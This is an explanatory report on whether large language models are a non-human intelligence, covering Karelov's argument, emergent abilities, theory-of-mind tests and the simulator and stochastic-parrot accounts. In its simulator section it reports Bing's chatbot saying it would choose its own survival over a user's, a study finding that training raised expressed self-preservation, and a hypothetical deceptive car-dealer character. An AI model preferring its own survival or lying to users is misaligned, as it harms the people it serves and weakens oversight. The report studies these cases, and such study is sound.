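# Sergey Karelov on large language models as a non-human intelligence

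## Who Karelov is and what he means by a non-human intelligence

Sergey Karelov is a Russian technologist who writes about artificial intelligence in his channel "Малоизвестное интересное" ("Little-known and interesting"). He claims that large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), are a non-human or "alien" intelligence. These models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and their developers then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. "Alien" here means that the models have a real ability to solve problems, but that its origin, workings or pattern of strengths differs deeply from the human kind.

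Published information about Karelov is sparse. *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and social consequences of the use of artificial intelligence technologies"), a 2018 working paper of the Russian International Affairs Council by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues, lists him as founder and chief technology officer of Witology and chair of the League of Independent IT Experts. His posts about language models were not accessible, so it is unclear when he began writing about them, how many people read him and exactly what he means by "non-human". This report therefore presents the argument in its general form and attributes to him only the views in the 2018 paper.

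In his chapter of that paper, on AI and geopolitics, Karelov describes artificial intelligence as a "metaphorical label" shared by a range of information technologies. The claim about language models uses "intelligence" literally, so it needs much more support.

### How a language model learns

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. Tikhomirov (2025), a Moscow State University researcher, gives two examples in the lecture *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* ("Large language models"). One is filling the gap in "The first man in space was ___", and the other is deciding whether "I ate a fried nail" is more plausible than "I ate a fried steak". To train a model, developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed it to the model one stretch at a time. For each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.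 If it gave the actual next token probability p, the error is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 but 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then works backwards through the network and shifts each of its billions of numerical weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After trillions of tokens, the model gives "Gagarin" a high probability in the first example, though nobody entered that fact by hand. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a model that predicts single tokens well can also write at length by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

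### The argument

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Large language models are intelligent.
2. Their intelligence differs deeply from ours.
3. So they are a non-human intelligence.

Given the definition above, the conclusion follows almost automatically, and any dispute has to be about the premises.

Some specialists deny that the models are intelligent at all. In his seminar slides, *Основы практического применения больших языковых моделей (LLM) в научно-технической деятельности* ("Fundamentals of the practical use of large language models in science and engineering"), Kudryavtsev (2025) defines such a model as a statistical predictor of the next token and adds that it is "not a mind, but a very complex autocomplete". He says he prepared the slides with a little help from a language model. His definition describes the training task fairly, but it doesn't follow that the model is not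 a mind. The task determines which outputs are rewarded, but not how the network computes them. Predicting the last line of a worked proof may well require something like working through the proof. Similarly, natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who play chess. Whether language models do compute anything of this kind is an empirical question. The relevant evidence includes abilities that seem to appear only in larger models and tests of whether a model can track what somebody else believes.

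Much also depends on what "intelligent" means. In the opening chapter of Karelov and colleagues, Dmitry Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous decision systems, reports that the usual working definition of AI is a program that can solve problems an adult human brain can solve. He notes that such definitions are based on outward behaviour and leave the nature of intelligence to philosophy. They also change over time. By his account, people thought at the start of 2016 that the board game Go required "strong" AI, which would ideally do at least whatever an adult can. That March, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion, and Go became a problem for "weak" AI, which handles one narrow task.

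Breadth is a better test of intelligence than any single task. No machine's performance could refute a critic who dismisses each task once a machine manages it, or a defender who counts every solved task as intelligence. The defender would also have to count pocket calculators as intelligent. In 2018, Sheftelovich wrote that knowing how to make a computer play football was of little use for machine translation. Unlike the systems he was describing, a language model translates, writes code and composes verse with the same set of weights. This makes the premise of intelligence much easier to defend for GPT-4 than for AlphaGo.

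In *Мыслят ли большие языковые модели?* ("Do large language models think?"), Mikhailov, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, asks whether the models carry out processes functionally equivalent to thinking. He argues that thinking doesn't require consciousness and that consciousness isn't a sufficient criterion for verifying it. He traces this position from Leibniz through the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Helmholtz held that seeing involves unconscious inference. For example, we judge how far away a tree is without noticing that we do. If that counts as thinking, some human thinking happens without awareness. A sceptic can reply that the person who sees the tree is still conscious, and that unconscious steps inside a conscious creature don't show what a wholly unconscious one could do. But the sceptic would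 have to argue for a link between thought and experience that many people assume.

### Four senses of "differs"

The premise that a non-human intelligence differs from ours is vague, because the difference could be of several kinds. The intelligence may differ in its origin (the process that produced it), its internal workings, its ability profile (what it does well and badly), or its goals. It may also have a different inner life, or none.

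Something can differ from humans in one of these respects without differing in the others. The octopus eye and the human eye, for example, evolved separately, but both use a lens to project an image onto a retina. Proving that language models have a strange origin therefore doesn't by itself justify warnings about strange goals.

The case is strongest for origin. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, makes it in his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*. He argues that the space of possible intelligences is large, and that animal intelligence, the only kind people had ever met, is a single point in it, or "a little cloud". Particular pressures shaped it. Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, so they have a drive for self-preservation. Natural selection gave them strong urges towards power, status, dominance and reproduction, along with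 ready-made survival rules such as fear, anger and disgust. They are also deeply social.

Language models went through none of this. They were shaped first by the prediction error described above, then by scores on tasks and ratings of their answers. How well a model predicts a token doesn't determine whether it starves or has offspring. These are facts about how developers build the systems. That these different pressures produce a different kind of mind is a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since selecting for different things usually produces different results.

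Karpathy had put the contrast more colourfully in October, in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) and then in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In an extract that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train by imitation and not by evolution, and that the result is "a different kind of intelligence". He also says that developers could and should make the ghosts somewhat more animal-like over time, so on his account the models' initial distance from animals isn't fixed.

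### What the models inherit from human text

Karpathy's explanation of the ghosts also contains the best objection to calling them alien. He says they imitate humans, through "the data that they've put on the Internet". To predict what people write, a model has to learn the categories people write with, such as that steaks are for eating and nails aren't, that insults lead to quarrels, and that a promise made on Monday still matters on Friday. The training procedure doesn't involve fear or status, but the training text is full of both, and a model trained on it can produce a convincing letter from a frightened or jealous man. On this view, a language model is about the least alien machine anyone has built, less alien than a chess engine that learned only by playing against itself.

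*Animals vs Ghosts* starts from Patel's interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that improve with more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Karpathy remarks that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among people who work on language models, and that they take it for granted that their models fit the lesson because the models improve with more computation. But the models start from a large amount of human knowledge, which makes them an odd example of a machine developing intelligence on its own.

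Researchers can measure how much of the human conceptual scheme models pick up. One method is to give people and models the same three words, such as "hammer", "nail" and "steak", and ask which is the odd one out. With enough triples, researchers can map which concepts each group treats as similar and compare the two maps. A close match would be strong evidence against the claim that models divide up the world in a way we couldn't recognise, but it would reveal little about how people and models came to divide it that way. A child learns "hot" from a stove as well as from a parent's warning, while a model trained on text alone has only the warning. The objection therefore limits the premise of difference without overturning it, because it makes strange concepts much less likely but leaves the origin as strange as before.

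### Workings, abilities and goals

Language models are not built by copying the human brain, which would be hard to do. According to Sheftelovich's chapter in Karelov and colleagues, a brain has about 100 billion neurons, and the largest simulation at the start of 2018 had covered 1.7 billion of them, running 2,400 times slower than a real brain. The artificial "neurons" in a language model are simple arithmetic units, distantly inspired by brain cells but sharing little with them beyond the name. Language models also learn differently. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy argues that they can't learn the way humans do because of "model collapse", in which a model trained on its own output produces narrower and more repetitive text with each round. People, by contrast, can think about a problem for a week with little new input and end up knowing more.

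These are differences in materials and in learning. It is harder to establish what a trained network does when it answers a question. According to another chapter of the 2018 paper, deep neural networks are closed to inspection, so people can't verify a decision before the system acts on it or analyse it properly afterwards. Researchers have since traced some, but far from all, of the computations inside language models. Until they have traced many more, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently that the reasoning inside is alien or that it is just like ours.

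The evidence for the ability profile is older than language models. Sheftelovich points out that it is much easier to teach a computer chess than football, while for most children it is roughly the reverse. He also describes errors no person would make. Changing a photograph in a way people can't see can make an image classifier label a panda as a monkey, and a harmless-looking pair of glasses can defeat face recognition. Such mistakes are good evidence that a system reaches its right answers differently from us, even when those answers match ours.

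Basing the claim on abilities is a problem because they keep changing. Sheftelovich listed writing a novel among the tasks too hard to formalise, and he saw no way of proving theorems that was essentially better than trying every chain of reasoning. Language models now write fiction and prove theorems. A list of GPT-4's peculiar weaknesses described one model in 2023, and its successors have different weaknesses. Someone who calls the models non-human because of what they can or can't do should say which model they mean and expect to revise the answer.

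The claims about goals and inner life have the weakest evidence and the highest stakes. If Mikhailov is right that thinking doesn't require consciousness, the argument doesn't depend on what the models feel. But to support a warning, it has to include the claim that they have goals. An odd origin or an odd pattern of mistakes makes a system hard to predict, but the system would need aims of its own to work against people on purpose.

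That distinction matters for Karelov's view of the danger, at least as it stood in 2018. He wrote in his chapter that the fear of a "revolt of the machines" had become minor compared with two new trends, which he drew from more than twenty national AI strategies. "AI nationalism" is when a state puts its own economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation. "AI nationalisation" is when it merges its resources with those of private companies to gain an advantage abroad. He thought the two trends together would produce an arms race that could end in one of two ways. The first was a "Big War", after which people would fight the next war with sticks and stones. The second was the "AI Singularity", in which the race would produce a strong AI that would remove both rivals as unnecessary. He also called this "the arrival of the forester", after a Russian joke in which two armies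 fight over a forest until the forester throws them both out.

The forester is a non-human intelligence in the sense that it belongs to neither side and has different goals from both. But Karelov thought the war far more likely, and such a war doesn't require a machine with any kind of mind. He even said that the military promise of AI so far existed only in the expectations of generals and politicians. He argued that past a certain point, the race would sustain itself whether or not the technology met those expectations.

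## Emergent abilities and theory of mind as evidence of intelligence

Much of the early evidence that language models are intelligent came from things nobody had specifically trained them to do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), a forerunner of ChatGPT, to predict text, yet it could do some arithmetic and answer some questions about what a character in a story believed. Researchers have argued ever since about how real such abilities are and how closely they resemble human ones.

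### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Performance usually improves by a predictable amount as models get bigger, so developers can estimate a larger model's score by extrapolating from the scores of smaller ones. This doesn't work for emergent abilities, because the smaller models all score close to zero and their scores don't indicate that a larger one will succeed.

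Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a jump like that can come from the way researchers score the answers, even though it looks as if the model has stopped guessing and grasped the method. Suppose an answer, such as the result of a long multiplication, is ten tokens long, and the researcher counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

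| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

On a test of 100 problems, a model in the first row would get about zero right and one in the second row about three, which looks like no ability, while a model in the last row would get 90. A researcher who gave credit for each correct token would see scores rise gradually.

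This is a good objection to the claim that abilities appear abruptly, but it doesn't count against the abilities themselves. The model in the last row still gets nine answers in ten right, even if the ability developed gradually. The strict score is also legitimate, since a product with one wrong digit is wrong. But a leap from 3% to 90% is not enough on its own to show that a model has acquired a new kind of understanding.

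Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research relied instead on the range of GPT-4's abilities. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they gave an early version of the model problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Their best-known example is a drawing of a unicorn. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, Bubeck often used a GPT-4 chatbot to make up unicorn stories for his young daughter, and wondered what the system thought a unicorn looked like. He asked it to draw one in TikZ, a programming language that builds pictures out of points, lines and shapes.

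To draw a unicorn, as GPT-4 does in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a model has to turn descriptions of unicorns into positions for a body, legs and a horn, which is hard to explain as copying a sentence. But outsiders couldn't search GPT-4's training data for similar drawings, and researchers who choose their own examples can easily choose flattering ones. The paper is better evidence that GPT-4 could do many kinds of tasks than of how it did any one of them.

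### The false-belief task

Psychologists already had a more controlled test, the false-belief task, in which the subject has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. They often use it to test for theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* describes the classic version, which researchers first used in 1985 with autistic children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look. To answer "in the basket", the child has to set aside knowing where the marble really is.

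Researchers give the story to a language model as text. For example, a woman finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. The model then has to complete a sentence about what is in the bag, which should end in "popcorn", and another about what she believes is in it, which should end in "chocolate".

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, tested successive language models on 40 theory-of-mind tasks. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reports that models published before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first GPT-3 solved about 40%, similar to children of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds. "Emerged" here mainly means that the ability was a by-product of learning to predict language, which could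 be true even if it had arrived gradually. In an interview with Gilson (2023), Kosinski asked, if a human brain can do it, "why shouldn't a silicon brain do it?"

A model could, however, get the popcorn story right by a shortcut, such as always giving the word on the label when the sentence contains "believes". *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a revised version of the study that a journal published in 2024, made this much harder. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the 40 tasks by hand, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had eight stories: one with a false belief, three closely matched ones with a true belief, and a reversed version of all four. Each story had two sentences to complete, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task.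 A model that chose at random between "popcorn" and "chocolate" would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

The older models now solved none of the tasks. A GPT-3 version from November 2022 and the ChatGPT model from March 2023 each solved 20%, although the predecessor of that GPT-3 version had solved 70% under the easier rules. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies.

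The metric objection applies here too. If every answer is equally hard and the mistakes are independent, a model needs to get about 90% of individual answers right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. So the apparent leap to GPT-4 could be a modest improvement that a strict scoring rule magnified. But both models did far better than chance, and simply reading off the label would have failed on the control stories.

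### Altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, took the opposite approach in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed the stories slightly so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the character can see what is in it despite the label. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 often passed the original task and then failed the altered one. Anyone who understood why the label misled the character in the original story would see why it doesn't when the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5's success therefore seems to have depended heavily on the story's familiar wording and structure.

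Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. These are reasoning models, trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. All four solved every ordinary Sally-Anne story, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the harder kind, where the question is what one character thinks another believes.

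Ullman's stories were online and the models might have trained on them, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, Jake, a shoe enthusiast, finds a see-through box labelled "nike shoes" that holds children's toys. Three of the models got full marks on it, and Grok-3-mini lost half a mark on one question.

But no model solved either of two other stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The models predicted that Adu would look for it on the chest, but the flower is in plain view, so he would see it as he came in. The second story is similar, except that the flower goes from a transparent bag of water into an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks on the second story and the others got none.

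De Haan and colleagues suggest that people picture the scene, while a model has to work out from the words that a flower on a suitcase is visible. The models may also recognise a famous test and give the usual answer. Claude's written reasoning about the suitcase calls it "a classic false belief task", though such reasoning doesn't always reveal how a model reached its answer. The shoe-box story doesn't settle the matter, because it states outright that Jake can see inside. Many people would probably also answer "the chest" if they read quickly.

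Some older results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce favour the second explanation. On a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (2024) answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A model that attributes a mistaken belief to almost everyone will get a perfect score on the classic test, so results reported without true-belief controls are almost no evidence of theory of mind.

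The researchers also ran Claude with its written reasoning switched off. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a box, writes a label on it and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer, noting that Jake had just put the toys there. They conclude that the model could solve the problem but didn't do so reliably, and that written reasoning makes success more dependable without adding a new kind of theory of mind. This is plausible, but each altered story came with only two questions, so small differences between models mean little.

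### A children's test for a machine

A child and a language model may pass the false-belief task for different reasons. De Haan and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid test of theory of mind. The subject has to attribute a mental state different from their own, and no simpler process should be enough to pass. A language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the Sally-Anne version of the task, which a four-year-old has almost certainly not read, so the same score is weaker evidence of theory of mind in the model. The comparison with six-year-olds applies only to test scores, since GPT-4 could also write computer programs, which six-year-olds can't do.

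Evidence from inside the networks helps a little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. A model needs to keep the two apart to solve the task properly, but wouldn't need to if it merely favoured the word on the label.

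*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes the question as contested and summarises a larger comparison by Trott and colleagues. Across 41 open-weight models, the bigger ones were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know. But the statistics of language didn't fully explain how people respond to the same cues, so people apparently also draw on something else, perhaps their experience of dealing with one another.

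*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model can correctly predict somebody's mental state but fail to act on that prediction. For example, it might correctly answer that a colleague missed Monday's meeting and doesn't know about the new deadline, and then draft her an email that assumes she does.

To count as intelligent, though, a model needs to solve problems of this kind, not to have a child's theory of mind. Current models do predict what misinformed people will do in stories they haven't seen, though less reliably when the story resembles a famous one. This is fairly good evidence for the premise that they are intelligent, but there is much less evidence that they do this the way people do.

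### Questions that people find easy

A sceptic may still wonder how an intelligent system could fail at tasks people find trivial. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that leading models could solve graduate-level problems yet still fail elementary ones, and that making them bigger didn't seem to fix this.

The most thorough recent test of this is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google project by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). They started with model blunders shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system. In one question, the model must count the coffee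 mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passed a family of four questions only if it answered each one correctly four times. The same five averaged 85.8% by that rule. All five could solve every family at least once, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently. Weaker models did far worse. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the lowest score under the strict rule as 18.6% and the highest, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as 92.4%.

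Passing a family again requires sixteen correct answers, which is a strict test. Astra got 97.8% of the questions right on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread randomly, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed many more, so its mistakes must have clustered in a few families. It has particular blind spots, much as people do with optical illusions, and answers nearly everything else correctly every time.

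Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. Visual errors are so common partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Even so, these are largely failures of perception, which don't by themselves show poor reasoning.

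According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models, even though a family's original question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters got it right. If their mistakes fell at random, people with that average would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human mistakes may cluster too, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, but many people would still not be perfectly consistent.

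The failures are better evidence that the models differ from us than that they are unintelligent. A person who can do research mathematics can almost always count mugs, but we can't safely assume the same of a language model. Because its mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a person's, users who judge it by human standards will trust it on tasks where it is unreliable.

But the exam makes the models look stranger than they are, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed and failures that looked absurd. An exam made the same way for people might include multiplying two eight-digit numbers mentally or reciting the previous page word for word, and would make us look very odd. So the scores don't measure how often models fail at simple things in ordinary use. The profile is also changing quickly. Every question family in the exam came from a question that at least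 one model got wrong in May or June 2026, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try.

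## Simulator or stochastic parrot: what produces the text

There are two well-known accounts of how a chatbot produces replies that read as if a person had written them. In one, a language model is a simulator, a system that can continue a text in the manner of many different characters. In the other, it is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together by probability without reference to their meaning. The simulator account fits well with the claim that language models are a non-human intelligence, but if the parrot account is right, they don't seem to be intelligent at all.

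### The model and its characters

The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), in *Simulators*, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a woman walking to the shop, but only the woman has a goal. A language model has likewise learned a rule for how texts continue. It produces a preacher if given the opening of a sermon, but if given the opening of a story about a smuggler, it produces a smuggler who works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra (singular simulacrum).

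In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander (2023) lists the kinds of machine that earlier writers on AI risk had imagined: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argues that a model like GPT-3 is none of these, though it can play any of them. The characters it plays vanish when the scene changes. Several with opposed aims can be present at once, and the model will write both the villain's plan and the careless mistake that ruins it.

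Janus generalises this into a "prediction orthogonality thesis", the claim that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. It must be able to simulate incompetent characters, because human writing is full of people getting things wrong. This makes the test results in the previous section harder to interpret, since a wrong answer may come from a model that can't do better or from one that is continuing the text as a confused person would.

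Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Before the user types anything, the model receives a hidden passage that works like the start of a script. It describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model then continues the assistant's lines. They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor in a scripted play, because the actor has studied one part in advance and the model hasn't settled on one.

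On their account, the simulator can do anything any of its characters can do, but has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. The claim about goals is weaker than it sounds, because it rests mostly on how developers train such models. If learning to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning inside the network, it doesn't rule out goals there either. Janus is more careful, and applies the account only insofar as training produced a system that does nothing but predict.

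### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of a settled character with the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other has up to twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. A person might choose a peach and answer every question about the peach. A chatbot will also say it has thought of something, but it needn't have. It makes up each answer to fit the previous ones. If it says the object is a fruit, it rules out teapots, and if it says the fruit isn't yellow, it rules out bananas, but many objects still fit its answers.

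The user can check this by giving up, asking what the object was, and then regenerating the reply. Suppose the model by then gives "apple" a probability of 0.5, "plum" 0.3 and "peach" 0.2. Two attempts will name the same object with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the second object will differ from the first 62% of the time. Both will fit the earlier answers. A person who had chosen a peach would say "a peach" every time.

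The opposite result, in which the chatbot says "apple" on every attempt, would prove less. It may have chosen an apple at the start, or "apple" may just be by far the most likely word at the end. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could easily play properly by writing the object down where the user can't see it. Reasoning models already write notes before they answer, so they can fix the object in advance, provided the notes are still in the text they receive on later turns.

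*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a shortened version of the game, a web application meant to show students that a chatbot doesn't look up its answers in a database. It likens the game to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the people answering haven't agreed on an object and only have to stay consistent with what the others have said. Wheeler's players were human, so a player without a fixed object isn't necessarily a strange kind of mind. It isn't a stupid one either, since keeping twenty answers consistent with some object is probably harder than remembering one chosen at the start.

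The chatbot's character may be as unsettled as the object. At the start of a conversation, the text fits many possible assistants, some blunt and some flattering, and each reply narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues call this a "superposition" of characters. They borrow the word from quantum physics, but here it just means a probability distribution.

They suggest using repeated answers to sort a chatbot's false statements too. If it is making something up, its story will change each time. If its information is out of date, it will repeat the same mistake. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as the champions. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but it has to adjust its story to the listener. Suppose a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer has two customers, one who knows only a car's mileage and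 one who knows only its age. It will lie to each about the fact they don't know, so an investigator who plays both customers can catch it. These are thought experiments, but they show how someone could study a character's honesty without deciding whether the system behind it believes anything.

### A human voice from a non-human system

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, reportedly told a user that "if I had to choose between your survival and my own", it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain this apparent fear or ruthlessness as role play. Nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a person with a body and a fear of death, and the text also includes many science fiction stories about machines that turn on people to save themselves. When a conversation starts to resemble one of those stories, the model continues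 the story.

The distinction between the system and the character it produces helps answer the objection that models trained on human writing can't be very alien. The character is familiar because it is made from what people have written. The system has no body to protect, and given a different opening it would produce a character who was eager to be switched off. Humanlike conversation is therefore poor evidence that the system is humanlike, but it isn't evidence that the system is alien either, since a human mind would also produce it. Evidence that the system is alien has to come from how developers build the models and how the models fail.

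The account also changes what someone warning about such systems has to prove, because a system may not need lasting aims of its own to work against people. A character's aims could be enough while the system plays that character. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its role play has real consequences, and someone who loses money to it will find little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part.

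### The other simulacrum

Russian readers may understand the word "симулякр" ("simulacrum") differently because it is closely associated with the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used it in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) for a sign that no longer refers to anything real. The word is common in Russian writing about AI. Orekhova (2026) asks in the subtitle of *Искусственный интеллект в образовании* ("Artificial intelligence in education") whether one can reach an agreement with a simulacrum. Aliev (2025), in *Metasimulacrum & AI simulation*, coins "metasimulacrum" for a hybrid form of simulation that goes beyond classical ideas about how signs relate to reality.

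Chatbots produce simulacra in both senses. When a chatbot cites a journal article that doesn't exist, the reference is a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense, because it has an author, a title and page numbers but points to nothing in the world. The polite assistant who offers the reference is a simulacrum in janus's sense, because it is a character run by an underlying system, and it would still be one if the article existed. Baudrillard's term usually implies a complaint, but janus's doesn't imply that the intelligence is fake, since a valid proof is still valid when a simulated mathematician writes it.

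### After reinforcement learning

Janus and Shanahan's group were mainly describing base models, which are trained only to predict text. Today's chatbots have also had extensive reinforcement learning. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their account applies after this further training, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

According to Janus's reasoning, a base model's training never rewards it for steering a conversation towards a particular outcome, because the model doesn't write any of the text it learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training can reward such steering. Janus also notes that in systems trained this way, the network and the agent it acts as tend to be the same thing. The more of a model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the riskier it is to assume that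 any goals it shows belong only to a character it is temporarily playing.

Alexander treats ChatGPT as a simulator that its developers have trained to play one character, the helpful assistant. Karpathy, in his essay on the space of minds, counts A/B testing among the pressures that shape a model. In such a test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the version that brings more of them back. Karpathy calls the result commercial evolution, as opposed to biological evolution. If he is right, models should have some lasting tendencies, such as trying to please, whichever character they are playing.

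This training doesn't reliably produce a calmer character. Shanahan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that some forms of reinforcement learning from human ratings made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. The training doesn't reliably produce a settled character either. When Claude changed its answer about Jake's box of toys in tests by de Haan and colleagues, it looked more like a player making up the object as the game goes on than like someone reporting a fixed opinion, although people also correct themselves when they have to explain an answer.

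So the simulator account describes base models well and current chatbots only partly. This doesn't much weaken the claim that the models are a non-human intelligence. A model with lasting tendencies would be more like a person in one respect, but those tendencies would come from task scores and user statistics, which did not shape human instincts.

### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the second account in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of their paper is about the costs of ever larger models, such as energy use and the prejudices that models pick up from their training text. The part about meaning runs roughly as follows:

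1. A language model learns from form alone, that is, from words and the order they come in.
2. Meaning connects words to something outside the text, including what a speaker is trying to get across.
3. So a language model has no access to meaning.
4. Its output seems meaningful because readers supply the sense, as they are used to doing with one another's words.

Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had defended the third step in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller expected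 it to be no help.

Language models now give sensible answers to questions like this. They have read far more than small talk, including a good deal about bears, but if reading more text helps, that is a problem for the third step. The order in which people put words depends partly on what the world is like, so it carries a lot of information about the world, and a good enough learner can extract some of it. The first premise is also less accurate than it was, because many current models learn from pictures as well as text, and reinforcement learning can reward a model when the program it wrote runs. A sceptic can reply that an image file is just more form, but a model that has learned to connect the word "bear" with pictures of bears has something that the octopus lacked.

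The fourth step is right about a lot of conversation. People who thought Bing was in love with them were mostly reading that love into its text. The step works less well for a computer program written by a model, because whether the program runs doesn't depend on how generously anyone reads it.

The word "stochastic" is less informative than it seems. *In defense of stochastic parrots* calls it a near-perfect description because the methods for training and running the models are statistical. The methods are statistical, but a developer can turn off the random choice and have the model output the most likely token every time. This doesn't change the network, so it can't give the model any understanding it lacked before. *Against LLM Reductionism* also points out that knowing a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't tell us how it works inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,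 tweeted in reply to the label, "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u." If people are parrots too, the label doesn't distinguish them from the models, but Altman's joke gives no reason to think they are.

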